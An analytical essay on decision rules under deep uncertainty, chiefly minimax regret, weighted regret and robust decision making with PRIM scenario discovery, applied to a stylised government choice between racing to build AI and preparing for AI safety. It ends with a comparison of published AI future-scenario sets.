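The choice moves from Heavy preparation to Moderate safety when w falls to 0.00125, and to Full speed when w falls to about 0.00011. Moderate safety is now chosen over a range of weights spanning a factor of about 11, so an analyst who knows only the order of magnitude of w may still be able to choose. But the result depends on the weight multiplied by the stakes, so if the analyst has underestimated the stakes by a factor of ten, both thresholds are ten times too high.

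Even with weights, the choice depends on which options are on the menu. Suppose the government can also choose the Verified halt, whose payoff in the safety scenario is now 95,000 instead of 95. The weight above which Heavy preparation beats Moderate safety then falls from 0.00125 to about 0.00045. At a weight of 0.001, adding the halt therefore changes the choice from Moderate safety to Heavy preparation, as it did in the original table.

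Halpern and Leung use the example of a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes to explain where weights could come from. The robot falls down a flight of stairs and breaks either one cupcake or ten, depending on how high the stairs are. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 either way. Checking the box first is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are.

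With equal weights, checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the other options. Expected value also favours checking if the two cases are equally likely, but a 51 per cent probability of either case is enough to change the choice. Under weighted regret, the robot still chooses to check until one of the weights falls just below a half.

Now a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each old weight by the chance of the evidence and then rescale, so the weight for ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. Continuing now has a weighted regret of about 3,900, less than 4,999, so the robot continues. Without weights, the news would make no difference, because the number of broken cupcakes under each hypothesis would stay the same, even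 if the passer-by had said that the first 990 were intact.

To reach Moderate safety in the same way, starting from equal weights, the government would need evidence 800 times as likely if transformative AI never comes as if safety work decides the outcome. To reach Full speed, it would need evidence about 9,200 times as likely. This method of updating is also appropriate only when a stable process generates the observations, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A changing AI industry may not meet that condition, and the analyst would then have to set the weights by judgement.

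That makes the weights look like probabilities, and Halpern and Leung agree that they can be rescaled into probabilities when there are finitely many distributions. But an analyst could use probabilities to average the distributions into a single forecast, whereas weighted regret multiplies each distribution's expected regret by its weight and takes the maximum. Weights also avoid a technical problem with infinite sets. If a coin's chance of heads could be any number between one third and two thirds, spreading probability evenly would give each exact number a probability of zero, but every number can have a weight of 1.

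### Sets of probability distributions

A less demanding approach uses a set of probability distributions without assigning weights to them. The analyst works out each option's expected regret under every distribution in the set, and chooses the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. This is ordinary minimax regret if the set contains every possible distribution, and it leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value if the set contains only one.

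With the base table's original stakes, suppose the advisers put the probability that safety work decides the outcome anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, and the only other scenario is no transformative AI. The largest expected regrets are then 33 for Full speed, 14.4 for Moderate safety and 22.5 for Heavy preparation, so Moderate safety wins. If the government dismisses every forecast below 50 per cent as implausible, Heavy preparation's largest expected regret falls to 12.5 and it wins instead. The cutoff now applies to forecasts rather than scenarios. Halpern and Leung likewise object that using an unweighted set of probability distributions still requires a sharp boundary between those that count and those that don't.

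When the safety scenario's stakes are multiplied by 1,000, the choice depends almost entirely on the highest probability in the set. The table below assumes the lowest probability is zero.

| How the analyst treats the safety scenario | Full speed wins | Moderate safety wins | Heavy preparation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes or excludes it | If excluded | Never | If included |
| Gives it a weight | Below 0.00011 | 0.00011 to 0.00125 | Above 0.00125 |
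| Sets a highest probability for it | Below 0.017% | 0.017% to 0.095% | Above 0.095% |
| Gives it a single probability | Below 0.017% | 0.017% to 0.095% | Above 0.095% |

The last two rows match to the precision shown, so using the whole set of forecasts leads to almost the same recommendation as using only the most alarmed forecaster's. Adding a hundred calmer forecasters would not change that recommendation.

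One way to restrict the set of probabilities is to require that an extreme scenario is never more likely than its core, as Anderson and Zachary proposed for electricity planning. The planner can also give a scenario a minimum probability or fix the ratio between two probabilities. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear programme can find the worst expected regret for each option.

Deciding which scenario is the core can settle the answer. If the no-AI scenario is the core of the base table and the safety scenario its extreme version, the largest expected regrets are 27.5 for Full speed, 13 for Moderate safety and 25 for Heavy preparation. Moderate safety wins. If the roles are reversed, the figures are 55, 20 and 12.5, and Heavy preparation wins. (Doom stands alone in both cases and has no influence.)

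An ordering is also too weak to offset very large stakes. A safety scenario that can be no more likely than its core can still have a probability of one half. With its stakes multiplied by 1,000, Moderate safety's largest expected regret is still about 10,000. To change the result, the planner would have to state a ratio, such as that the safety scenario is at most one two-thousandth as likely as the no-AI scenario. Moderate safety would then win, but the planner would have supplied the kind of number the method was meant to avoid.

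### Is there a hidden probability assignment?

Critics who suspect that minimax regret involves hidden probabilities are partly right. When the decision-maker can draw lots, the minimax regret choice is also optimal under a particular set of probabilities, called "least favourable". For the base table, these were 51 per cent for no transformative AI and 49 per cent for the safety scenario. Anderson and Zachary cite a similar result by Shapiro and Kleywegt for decisions that allow any compromise, such as splitting a budget, provided the costs are convex.

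These probabilities depend on the stakes as well as on the menu. When the stakes in the safety scenario rise by a factor of 1,000, its supporting probability drops from 49 per cent to about one in 1,050. When they rise by a factor of a million, it drops to about one in a million. It falls because it is the value at which Moderate safety and Heavy preparation are equally good on average. A person would have no reason to lower their estimate of how likely the scenario is just because more lives depended on it. The probabilities also don't determine how to split the budget, since at those values every division between the two strategies has the same expected payoff.

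Without splits or lotteries, there may be no supporting probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and the following costs, which are also the regrets.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret picks X, but no probabilities make X's expected cost as low as both Y's and Z's. X does at least as well as Z only if scenario A has a probability of at least three quarters, because X costs 1 unit less than Z in A and 3 units more in every other scenario. X does at least as well as Y only if A has a probability of at most one third, because X costs 4 units more than Y in A.

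The reason is that a coin toss between Y and Z has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than X's in every scenario. Minimax regret selects X only because the coin toss isn't among the options. So minimax regret doesn't always rely on hidden probabilities, but this example doesn't reflect well on the rule, because no probabilities for the scenarios could make X the best choice on average.

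### Whether robustness depends on probabilities

The suspicion is better founded for a related rule, *robust satisficing*, which advises choosing a strategy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine it in *Tough enough?*. The rule is associated with robust decision making, a method developed at RAND that tests strategies against many computer-generated scenarios. "Well enough" usually means with small regret. If the regret limit in the base table is 20 points, Moderate safety passes in all three scenarios, while Full speed and Heavy preparation each pass in two.

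Mogensen and Thorstad would prefer a fixed standard, because a limit on regret makes the result depend on which options are available. Adding the Verified halt raises Moderate safety's regret in the safety scenario to 55, so Moderate safety passes in only two scenarios and ties with Full speed and the halt. If passing meant scoring at least 30 points, adding the halt would not change the other strategies' results. A fixed standard also fits the ordinary idea of catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people discovered it was already unavoidable, even though nobody's choice would then have any regret.

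Their main worry is that an analyst can't say one strategy does well in more futures than another without some measure of how many futures each does well in. If the measure counts every listed scenario once, the rule is the same as weighting the scenarios equally, with a payoff of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own measure of robustness in 1972.

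Counting probability distributions instead of scenarios seems to lead back to a single probability. Suppose the analyst gives half the measure to a forecast of 10 per cent and half to a forecast of 30 per cent. If those halves are probabilities that each forecast is correct, the analyst's own forecast should be 20 per cent. Savage raised this objection to probabilities of probabilities, and it is awkward for planners who turned to robustness because they thought the evidence justified no single number.

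One reply is that the halves are not probabilities, because probabilities apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the forecasts need not form such a list. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, it can be right to have no precise forecast. On that view, neither 10 nor 30 per cent is the correct forecast, and the analyst can measure how much of the range supports a strategy without saying how likely each number is to be correct.

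Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. The measure may appeal to people only because they treat it as a probability. Many planners also describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one of them is correct. And the reply fails when the analyst counts scenarios, as most studies of this kind do, because exactly one scenario will come true. In *Tough enough?*, the published version of the paper, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) still suggest that the concern "may be answerable".

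Minimax regret avoids this particular problem because it ignores how many scenarios a strategy does well in, but doing well in many scenarios is part of what makes robustness attractive. Suppose one strategy has a regret of 20 in a single scenario and 0 in 99 others, while its rival has a regret of 19 in all 100. Minimax regret picks the rival. The objection that the rival does worse in 99 of the 100 scenarios relies on counting them, and the count is a good reason to prefer the first strategy only if the remaining scenario isn't far more likely than the others.

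## Splitting and merging scenarios

Counting scenarios is an unreliable guide because an analyst can list the same future once or several times. Suppose the government's advisers divide the scenario in which safety work decides the outcome into one version where the United States leads in AI and another where China does. If each strategy scores the same in both versions, the table has an extra row but no extra information. Minimax regret is immune to this kind of change. Milnor made the immunity one of his axioms and called it column duplication, because his tables have a column for each scenario. Write C(M, S) for the options that a rule chooses from menu M with scenario set S. Then

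if u(a, t) = u(a, s) for every option a in M, then C(M, S with t added) = C(M, S).

Minimax regret satisfies this because the copy t has the same benchmark as s. Every option therefore has the same regret in t as in s, so adding t doesn't change any option's maximum regret.

Equal weighting violates the condition. It applies the *principle of insufficient reason*, under which people with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. The principle doesn't specify how finely to divide the possibilities.

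| Scenarios listed | Total payoffs: Full speed / Moderate / Heavy | Equal weighting | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scenario once | 58 / 86 / 85 | Moderate safety | Moderate safety |
| "Safety work decides the outcome" twice | 63 / 126 / 145 | Heavy preparation | Moderate safety |
| "No transformative AI" six times | 308 / 306 / 210 | Full speed | Moderate safety |

The second row implies a 25 per cent chance that transformative AI never comes, and the third row implies 75 per cent, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

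A scenario can be split by a detail that is irrelevant to the decision. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes an investor who chooses between stocks by weighting three economic scenarios equally. The best stock averages 41 and the next best 40.3. If the investor splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, so the investor chooses the second stock instead. The investor would switch back on learning that Mars is lifeless. Cordone (2024), in *Decision-making under ignorance*, uses the day of the week in the same way.

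Sinn (1980), one of the principle's defenders, points out that Savage's theory of expected utility requires personal probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. He proposes giving each of n scenarios a probability of 1/n when nothing else is known. But whoever applies this rule still has to choose n. In the equal-weight comparison by Rennels and colleagues, for instance, each climate model had a probability of one in a hundred because the researchers had built 100 of them.

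### Arrow and Hurwicz on ignorance

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz wanted a theory of choice for people who know so little that even the list of scenarios is arbitrary. Hurwicz worked on it in a series of notes in 1951, and the joint paper, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first appeared in 1972. In the reprint (Arrow and Hurwicz 1977), they stress that their criterion, unlike theories of personal probability, does not presuppose a fixed list of states of nature.

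They require the choice to respect dominance and not to depend on unchosen options, the labels of options or scenarios, or duplicate scenarios. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks the condition on duplicates captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) calls any model of rational choice that violates this condition "ill-defined".

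Together the four conditions imply that only an option's best and worst payoffs can matter. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose one option pays 0, 0 and 10 in three scenarios, and another pays 10, 10 and 0. Each option pays the same in the first two scenarios, so the analyst can merge them. The first option then pays 0 and 10, and the second pays 10 and 0. They differ only in how the scenarios are labelled, so they are equally good. Relabelling the original scenarios for the second option then shows that 0, 0, 10 is as good as 0, 10, 10. By dominance, an option that pays 0, 7 and 10 must lie between those two, so it is equally good and the 7 makes no difference.

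In the base table, Full speed's best and worst payoffs are 50 and 3, and Moderate safety's are 44 and 2. Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore rank Full speed at least as high as Moderate safety, even though Moderate safety is 35 points better when safety work decides the outcome. Hurwicz's own rule ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs. It never picks Moderate safety, because Full speed wins if the weight on the best payoff is below about 23 per cent and Heavy preparation wins if it is above.

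This result doesn't apply to minimax regret, which violates the condition about unchosen options. But duplication has a similar effect on regrets. The proof that Puppe and Schlag adapt from Milnor first adjusts the table so that every scenario has the same benchmark. Duplication, with the help of symmetry and dominance, then makes all the regrets between an option's largest and smallest irrelevant, and the axiom in favour of mixtures makes the smallest irrelevant too. So the condition that stops copies of a scenario from counting also helps explain why a strategy gets no credit for doing well in 99 scenarios out of 100.

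### What the immunity costs

In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that sensitivity to splitting can't be a decisive objection to equal weighting, because every plausible rule shares it. His proof uses three options.

| Payoffs | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2, first half | Scenario 2, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
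| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Option A yields 2 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, while option B yields 1 and 2, so symmetry makes them equally good. If splitting scenario 2 in half doesn't change how options compare, A and B are still equally good afterwards. Option C yields 2 in scenario 1, 2 in the first half of scenario 2 and 1 in the second half. Swapping scenario 1 with that second half turns B into C, so symmetry makes B and C equally good too. By transitivity, A is then as good as C. But C is better than A in the first half of scenario 2 and equal to it everywhere else. A rule unaffected by splitting must therefore give up at least one of symmetry, transitivity, independence of unchosen options, and the principle that an option which is sometimes better and never worse is preferable.

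Minimax regret gives up the last two. All three options in the table have a maximum regret of 1, so it ranks A and C equally. Breaking ties by the next-largest regret would correct that mistake, but the ranking would no longer be immune to splitting scenarios. Before the split, A and B still tie, because each has one regret of 1 and one of 0. After the split, A has two regrets of 1 and B has only one, so B wins.

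Whether this proves Gustafsson's larger claim depends on how bad the remaining violations are. A government could break exact ties by dominance alone and rarely notice the difference. Violating independence is more serious, for the reasons the Verified halt showed.

Gustafsson also suggests treating two scenarios as distinct if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The American-led and Chinese-led versions would then be distinct, because an offer of joint research to Beijing could turn out differently in each. Unfortunately, this principle also separates the investor's two scenarios, because a bet on Martian life would have different outcomes in them. Gustafsson concedes that his principle would probably produce a huge number of scenarios.

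The principle refers to possible options because the available ones can change. When the analyst split the safety scenario by whether an attempted halt would hold, the two halves were duplicates for the three original strategies. Adding the halt as an option made them different and raised the benchmark in only one. Two analysts who agree that duplicates are harmless may still disagree about which scenarios are duplicates if they consider different options.

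### Merging by averaging

Analysts usually merge scenarios that seem similar, rather than exact copies, and average their payoffs, which can change the strategy that minimax regret selects. The four-scenario table includes a scenario in which AI is safe by default, with payoffs of 200 for Full speed, 170 for Moderate safety and 90 for Heavy preparation. Moderate safety won there with a maximum regret of 30. If an analyst merges that scenario and the one in which safety work decides the outcome into a single scenario, "Powerful AI arrives", and averages each strategy's two payoffs, Full speed gets 102.5, Moderate safety 105 and Heavy preparation 75.

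| Regrets after merging | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| Powerful AI arrives | 2.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Doom whatever we do | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Maximum regret** | **2.5** | **6** | **30** |

Full speed now has the lowest maximum regret. Its regret of 55 in the world where safety work mattered has almost disappeared, because that world is now averaged with the safe world, where its payoff is high. Moderate safety's largest remaining regret is the 6 points it loses if transformative AI never comes.

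A simple average also assumes that the two kinds of arrival are equally likely, which applies the principle of insufficient reason to a table that was supposed to need no probabilities. Full speed wins only if the safety scenario gets less than about 55 per cent of the weight in the merged row, and Moderate safety wins if it gets more.

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating regrets. If the analyst averaged regrets instead of payoffs, the merged row would be 27.5, 25 and 55, each 25 points higher than before, and Moderate safety would win. Averaging payoffs compares each strategy with the best choice for a planner who knows only that powerful AI has arrived, whose average payoff is 105. Averaging regrets compares it with the best choices for a planner who also knows whether the AI is safe by default, whose average payoff is 130. Rennels and colleagues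 use the first method for the uncertain quantities inside each climate model. The probability limits that Anderson and Zachary propose use the second.

Neither method is wrong in itself. Expected value requires averaging payoffs if the weights are well founded. But if an analyst averages over some uncertainties and takes the worst case over others, the verdict depends on which uncertainties are placed within a row and which are split between rows.

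### Splitting a row that was already an average

Splitting the merged row restores the case that determined the choice, so minimax regret again selects Moderate safety. But the safety scenario in the base table may also combine several cases. Suppose again that its payoffs are percentage chances of a future worth 100. An analyst could split this scenario by how hard the safety problem turns out to be (the shares are again invented).

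| How hard the problem is | Share of the scenario | Regret: Full speed | Regret: Moderate safety | Regret: Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy succeeds | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate safety is enough | 35% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Heavy preparation succeeds | 20% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No strategy succeeds | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the one row with these four makes the maximum regrets across the base table 100, 100 and 25, so Heavy preparation wins, although the average payoffs haven't changed. The calculation no longer uses the shares, so Heavy preparation would still win if it were uniquely successful in 1 per cent of the scenario instead of 20. The unsplit table would then give payoffs of 5, 40 and 41, and Moderate safety would win easily, with a maximum regret of 6.

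Splitting an averaged scenario into separate cases can raise an option's maximum regret but never lower it, because its regret in the averaged scenario is at most the average of its regrets in the separate cases, which is at most the largest of them. Maximum regrets from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies divide the future equally finely. A finer division is not always better, because a table that separates every case in which one strategy happens to succeed and another to fail discards whatever the analyst knew about how often each case occurs.

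One workable policy is to average scenarios only where there is good evidence for the weights, such as measured failure rates, and to keep them separate where experts disagree about the weights. Under this policy, "safe by default" and "safety work decides the outcome" should have separate rows. Different levels of difficulty for the safety problem seem to need separate rows too, since nobody has measured how hard it is. Heavy preparation then has a maximum regret of 110, which occurs when AI is safe by default. Full speed and Moderate safety tie at 100, although Full speed also fails in cases where Moderate safety would have been enough.

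### When the immunity fails

Adding an exact copy of a scenario leaves the minimax regret verdict unchanged only if the calculation ignores probabilities. Suppose advisers give the safety scenario a 1.5 per cent chance and the analyst excludes anything below 1 per cent. The scenario stays in the table and Moderate safety wins. If the analyst first splits it into American-led and Chinese-led versions at 0.75 per cent each, both fall below the cutoff and Full speed wins. A cutoff therefore has to apply to the combined probability of all scenarios that have the same payoffs.

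Anderson and Zachary's remedy for extreme scenarios has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a core scenario with a regret of 4 and an extreme version with a regret of 20 together counted as a regret of 12. If the analyst lists the extreme version twice and allows each copy to be as likely as the core, the group counts as 14.7. With 19 copies it counts as 19.2, close to the 20 that the remedy was meant to reduce. The planner can prevent this by limiting the combined probability of the extremes in a group.

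Halpern and Leung's weights are less sensitive to splitting a scenario. They need not add up to one, so both halves can keep the original scenario's full weight, and the largest weighted regret stays the same. If an analyst divided the weight between the halves, as though it were a probability, the largest weighted regret could change.

### Copies and separate routes

Immunity to duplication is valuable when people with a stake in the answer help write the list of scenarios. Under equal weighting, a ministry that wanted more safety spending could get Heavy preparation chosen by adding just one extra copy of the safety scenario, whereas under minimax regret extra copies would not change the result.

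But scenarios with the same payoffs can be separate dangers rather than copies of one. Suppose engineers identify ten independent ways in which an unprepared society could lose control of AI, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 40 per cent. If the ten were instead mutually exclusive versions of a single 5 per cent danger, the total would be only 5 per cent. The regret table has ten identical rows in both cases. Minimax regret treats them as one row, which understates the case for preparing against ten separate dangers. Equal weighting counts all ten, which overstates the case for preparing against a single danger. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about how the probabilities combine.

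The number of scenarios listed for a danger is weak evidence of how likely it is, since researchers can describe more versions of a danger they have studied for twenty years than of one they noticed last month. Still, ten independent routes to an outcome are a good reason to think it is not far-fetched. Under minimax regret, they can help the outcome pass a plausibility cutoff. Once the outcome is in the table, further routes to it don't change the verdict.

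## Computer-generated and hand-picked scenarios

An analyst can list scenarios by hand or give a computer a model of the problem and have it generate thousands. Robust decision making, the RAND method, takes the second approach. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Robust decision making has its roots in an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British task force needed about two months to get there, and sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome in that time. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant for insight, not prediction. Robust decision making instead uses such models to find the futures in which a plan would fail.

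The analyst first lists the uncertainties that nobody controls, the options, the measures of success, and the relations between them, usually in the form of a simulation model. The computer draws a value for every uncertainty, which makes one scenario, and runs each option through the model. It does this hundreds or thousands of times and calculates every option's regret in each scenario. The analyst then looks for the conditions in which a promising option has high regret, revises the option or invents a new one, and runs the model again. In most studies, the analyst prefers the option that keeps regret below some limit in the most scenarios, rather than the one with the lowest maximum regret. Mogensen and Thorstad suspected that this rule involves hidden probabilities.

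Lempert illustrates the method with a choice between four climate policy options: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. The researchers' model had thirty uncertain inputs. They kept only combinations that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, and in which new technology spread no faster than the fastest case on record. From these, an algorithm then picked 1,611 scenarios that differed from one another as much as possible. Emissions in the middle of this century varied by up to a factor of ten across the scenarios. The tax and subsidies together were robust both by minimax regret and by the number of scenarios in which their regret was low.

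The limit on how fast technology can spread was reasonable for power stations, but in a model of AI it would exclude an unprecedented acceleration from every scenario the computer ran.

### Finding where a strategy fails

If a thousand runs contain a hundred failures, the analyst needs a short description of what the failures have in common. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, calls the search for this description *scenario discovery*. Bryant and Lempert developed the method further in a 2010 paper, using an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

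PRIM starts with a box that contains every run, with one dimension for each uncertain input. It considers cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range and makes the cut that most improves the concentration of failures in the box. As the modelling toolkit TMIP-EMAT explains, the smaller box then replaces the old one, and the algorithm repeats the process until it meets a stopping rule. Two scores describe the result:

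coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box.

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a worked example in EMA Workbench, imitates Bryant and Lempert's analysis using 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The starting box contains every run, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density is 10 per cent. Each cut removes about a tenth of the remaining runs, so it takes roughly 28 cuts to reach the final box of 45 runs. All 45 are cases of interest, so the density is 100 per cent, but the box leaves out the other 44, so the coverage is 51 per cent. The box also restricts six inputs at once, which makes it hard to explain to a minister. Stopping earlier would have given a simpler box that held more of the cases of interest, but also some other runs.

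PRIM can also mistake chance patterns for real ones. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists nine inputs from a study of biofuels and how often each reappeared when analysts repeated the search. The inputs reappeared only 50 to 70 per cent of the time when analysts matched the original coverage, and 80 to 100 per cent when they matched the density. The suggested remedy is to test each restriction for statistical significance and discard boxes that fail.

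The analyst has to define failure, and a significance test doesn't help with that. One setting in OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy modellers, counts a run as high-cost if its cost is above the 75th percentile. About a quarter of the runs are then high-cost however good the strategy is, and widening the range of an input can change which runs those are. A fixed limit on cost or regret avoids this.

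### Whether more scenarios help

*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* notes that many planning frameworks recommend "scenario-neutral" analysis, which tests policies over plausible futures without judging how likely those futures are. When a computer generates thousands of scenarios, somebody still chooses the ranges it draws them from, so the analysis can seem more neutral than it is because nobody picked the individual scenarios.

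The base table can show what difference this makes. In this version, a number e between 0 and 1 replaces the no-AI and safety scenarios and represents how much the outcome depends on safety work. The payoffs match the no-AI scenario when e is 0 and the safety scenario when e is 1, and they change linearly in between. The doom scenario is left out because it had no influence on the choice. The computer draws many values of e.

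| Range of e | Spread of the draws | Maximum regret: Full speed / Moderate / Heavy | Choice by maximum regret | Choice by average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Even | 55 / 20 / 25 | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation |
| 0 to 1 | Twice as dense below 0.5 | 55 / 20 / 25 | Moderate safety | Moderate safety |
| 0.1 to 1 | Even | 55 / 20 / 17 | Heavy preparation | Heavy preparation |
| 0 to 0.25 | Even | 4.25 / 6 / 25 | Full speed | Full speed |

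Because the payoffs change linearly, each strategy's regret is greatest at one end of the range. Maximum regret therefore depends only on the two ends of the range, and raising the lower end from 0 to 0.1 changes which strategy is chosen. Average regret also depends on how densely the draws cover each part of the range, so the sampling plan acts as a probability distribution, whether or not the analyst thinks of it as one.

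More draws make it less likely that a sample misses the low end of the range. With 20 uniform random draws between 0 and 1, the lowest value may be well above 0, so minimax regret picks Heavy preparation in about 18 per cent of samples. With 100 draws, this happens in about one sample in a thousand. But if the range should have started at 0.1 instead of 0, adding draws only makes the wrong answer more consistent.

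Real models have many inputs, and random draws rarely reach the corners where several are extreme together. With thirty independent inputs, the chance that one draw falls in the most unfavourable tenth of every range is 1 in 10³⁰. If the greatest regret lies in such a corner, a bigger sample keeps finding worse cases without getting near the worst one. The analyst can search for the corner directly, but its position depends on the ranges. (Where a model has thresholds or tipping points, the greatest regret may also lie somewhere in the middle.)

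PRIM's results depend less on how the draws are spread. If failure means a regret above 10, Moderate safety fails when e is above about 0.74. When a larger share of the draws falls below 0.5, this boundary does not move, but the proportion of runs that fail drops from 26 to 17 per cent. Reporting the boundary is therefore safer than reporting the proportion.

### A test on a polluted lake

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) describe their paper, *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, as the first to measure how much the choice of scenarios matters. They used the Lake Problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Releasing less costs money, but releasing too much can push the lake past a tipping point. Five inputs are uncertain, including how much pollution arrives naturally and how fast the lake removes it.

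The researchers generated 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, 18,000 scenarios in total. Some sets clustered around four different futures, some ran along a line from the worst conditions to the best, and some covered the ranges evenly. They evaluated 4,611 pollution plans in every scenario and scored each plan with eleven measures of robustness, including minimax regret, maximin and the plain average.

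The scores often changed by more than 10 per cent from one kind of scenario set to another. The rankings changed much less. To compare two rankings, McPhail and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is based on pairs of plans. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D)/(C + D).

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was fairly high for most of the robustness measures, and the number of scenarios in a set made little difference. The main exceptions were measures of the shape of the distribution, such as its skew.

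This is encouraging for planners, but it is weaker evidence about which plan ranks first. The 4,611 plans form about 10.6 million pairs, and swapping the best two reverses only one of them, so Kendall's τ would fall by less than one part in a million. In the base table, removing the no-AI scenario swaps Moderate safety and Heavy preparation, and τ falls from 1 to one third. McPhail and colleagues might reply that the top two of several thousand pollution plans are probably much alike, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But racing to build AI and halting it are very different, so the wrong choice between them could matter much more.

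All 300 sets also came from the same five ranges and the same model of the lake. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport study by Kwakkel and colleagues in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when the range was wide.

Scenarios matter more when the analyst also uses them to design the options, because they then help determine which options exist as well as how the options compare. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* studies reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin and finds important differences between the designs that are robust under different groups of climate scenarios. McPhail and colleagues instead used a fixed set of plans, which they found by optimising for one reference scenario. Optimising for a single scenario is common, but it can limit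 the range of options. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* reports that searching under several carefully chosen scenarios produced more varied and more robust plans than searching under one.

### Hand-picked futures for AI

Most published scenarios for advanced AI come from experts rather than a computer. McPhail and colleagues found that hand-made sets in water planning usually have three to nine scenarios. The AI sets are similar in size.

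RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. They differ in whether a few actors or many develop AGI, and in whether the outcome strengthens the United States, strengthens its rivals, weakens both, or halts development. The researchers chose scenarios with the greatest potential impact, even if they were unlikely, and revised them after 26 interviews. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they don't claim that the set is complete.

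*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a single story until superhuman AI arrives, then splits into two endings. In one, the developers keep racing and lose control of the AI, and in the other, they slow down and retain control.

Officials have begun to build their own sets of scenarios. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the workshop's five scenarios for 2030 in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier. The organisers chose them to draw attention to neglected risks.

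| Scenario set | Closest to no transformative AI | Closest to unavoidable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Two futures in which development halts | "The AGI Coup", which disempowers the United States and its adversaries |
| *AI 2027* | None | The ending in which developers keep racing |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | "AI Stall", in which AI in 2030 is barely better than today's | "Rogue ASI", with one or more uncontrollable superintelligences |

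None of the three has a scenario that matches the top row of the base table. AI Stall is the closest, but it describes 2030, not the whole century, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that even today's AI would go on to transform the economy. RAND's two halts are also poor substitutes, because someone has to bring about a halt, and the base table treated halting as an option.

None of the sets treats catastrophe as inevitable, either. *AI 2027* has an ending in which humans avoid it, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose international cooperation to prevent uncontrollable systems from being built. Leaving out futile scenarios matters little, because they don't affect minimax regret. But leaving out the no-AI scenario moves the base table's choice from Moderate safety to Heavy preparation.

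Other sets make the same omission deliberately. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started from 25 factors that its team had drawn up through rounds of discussion, and its *Advanced AI possible futures* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, without judging whether or when it will emerge. That is a sensible way to study AGI's effect on geopolitics, but a government can't use it to work out how much it would regret preparing for AGI that never comes.

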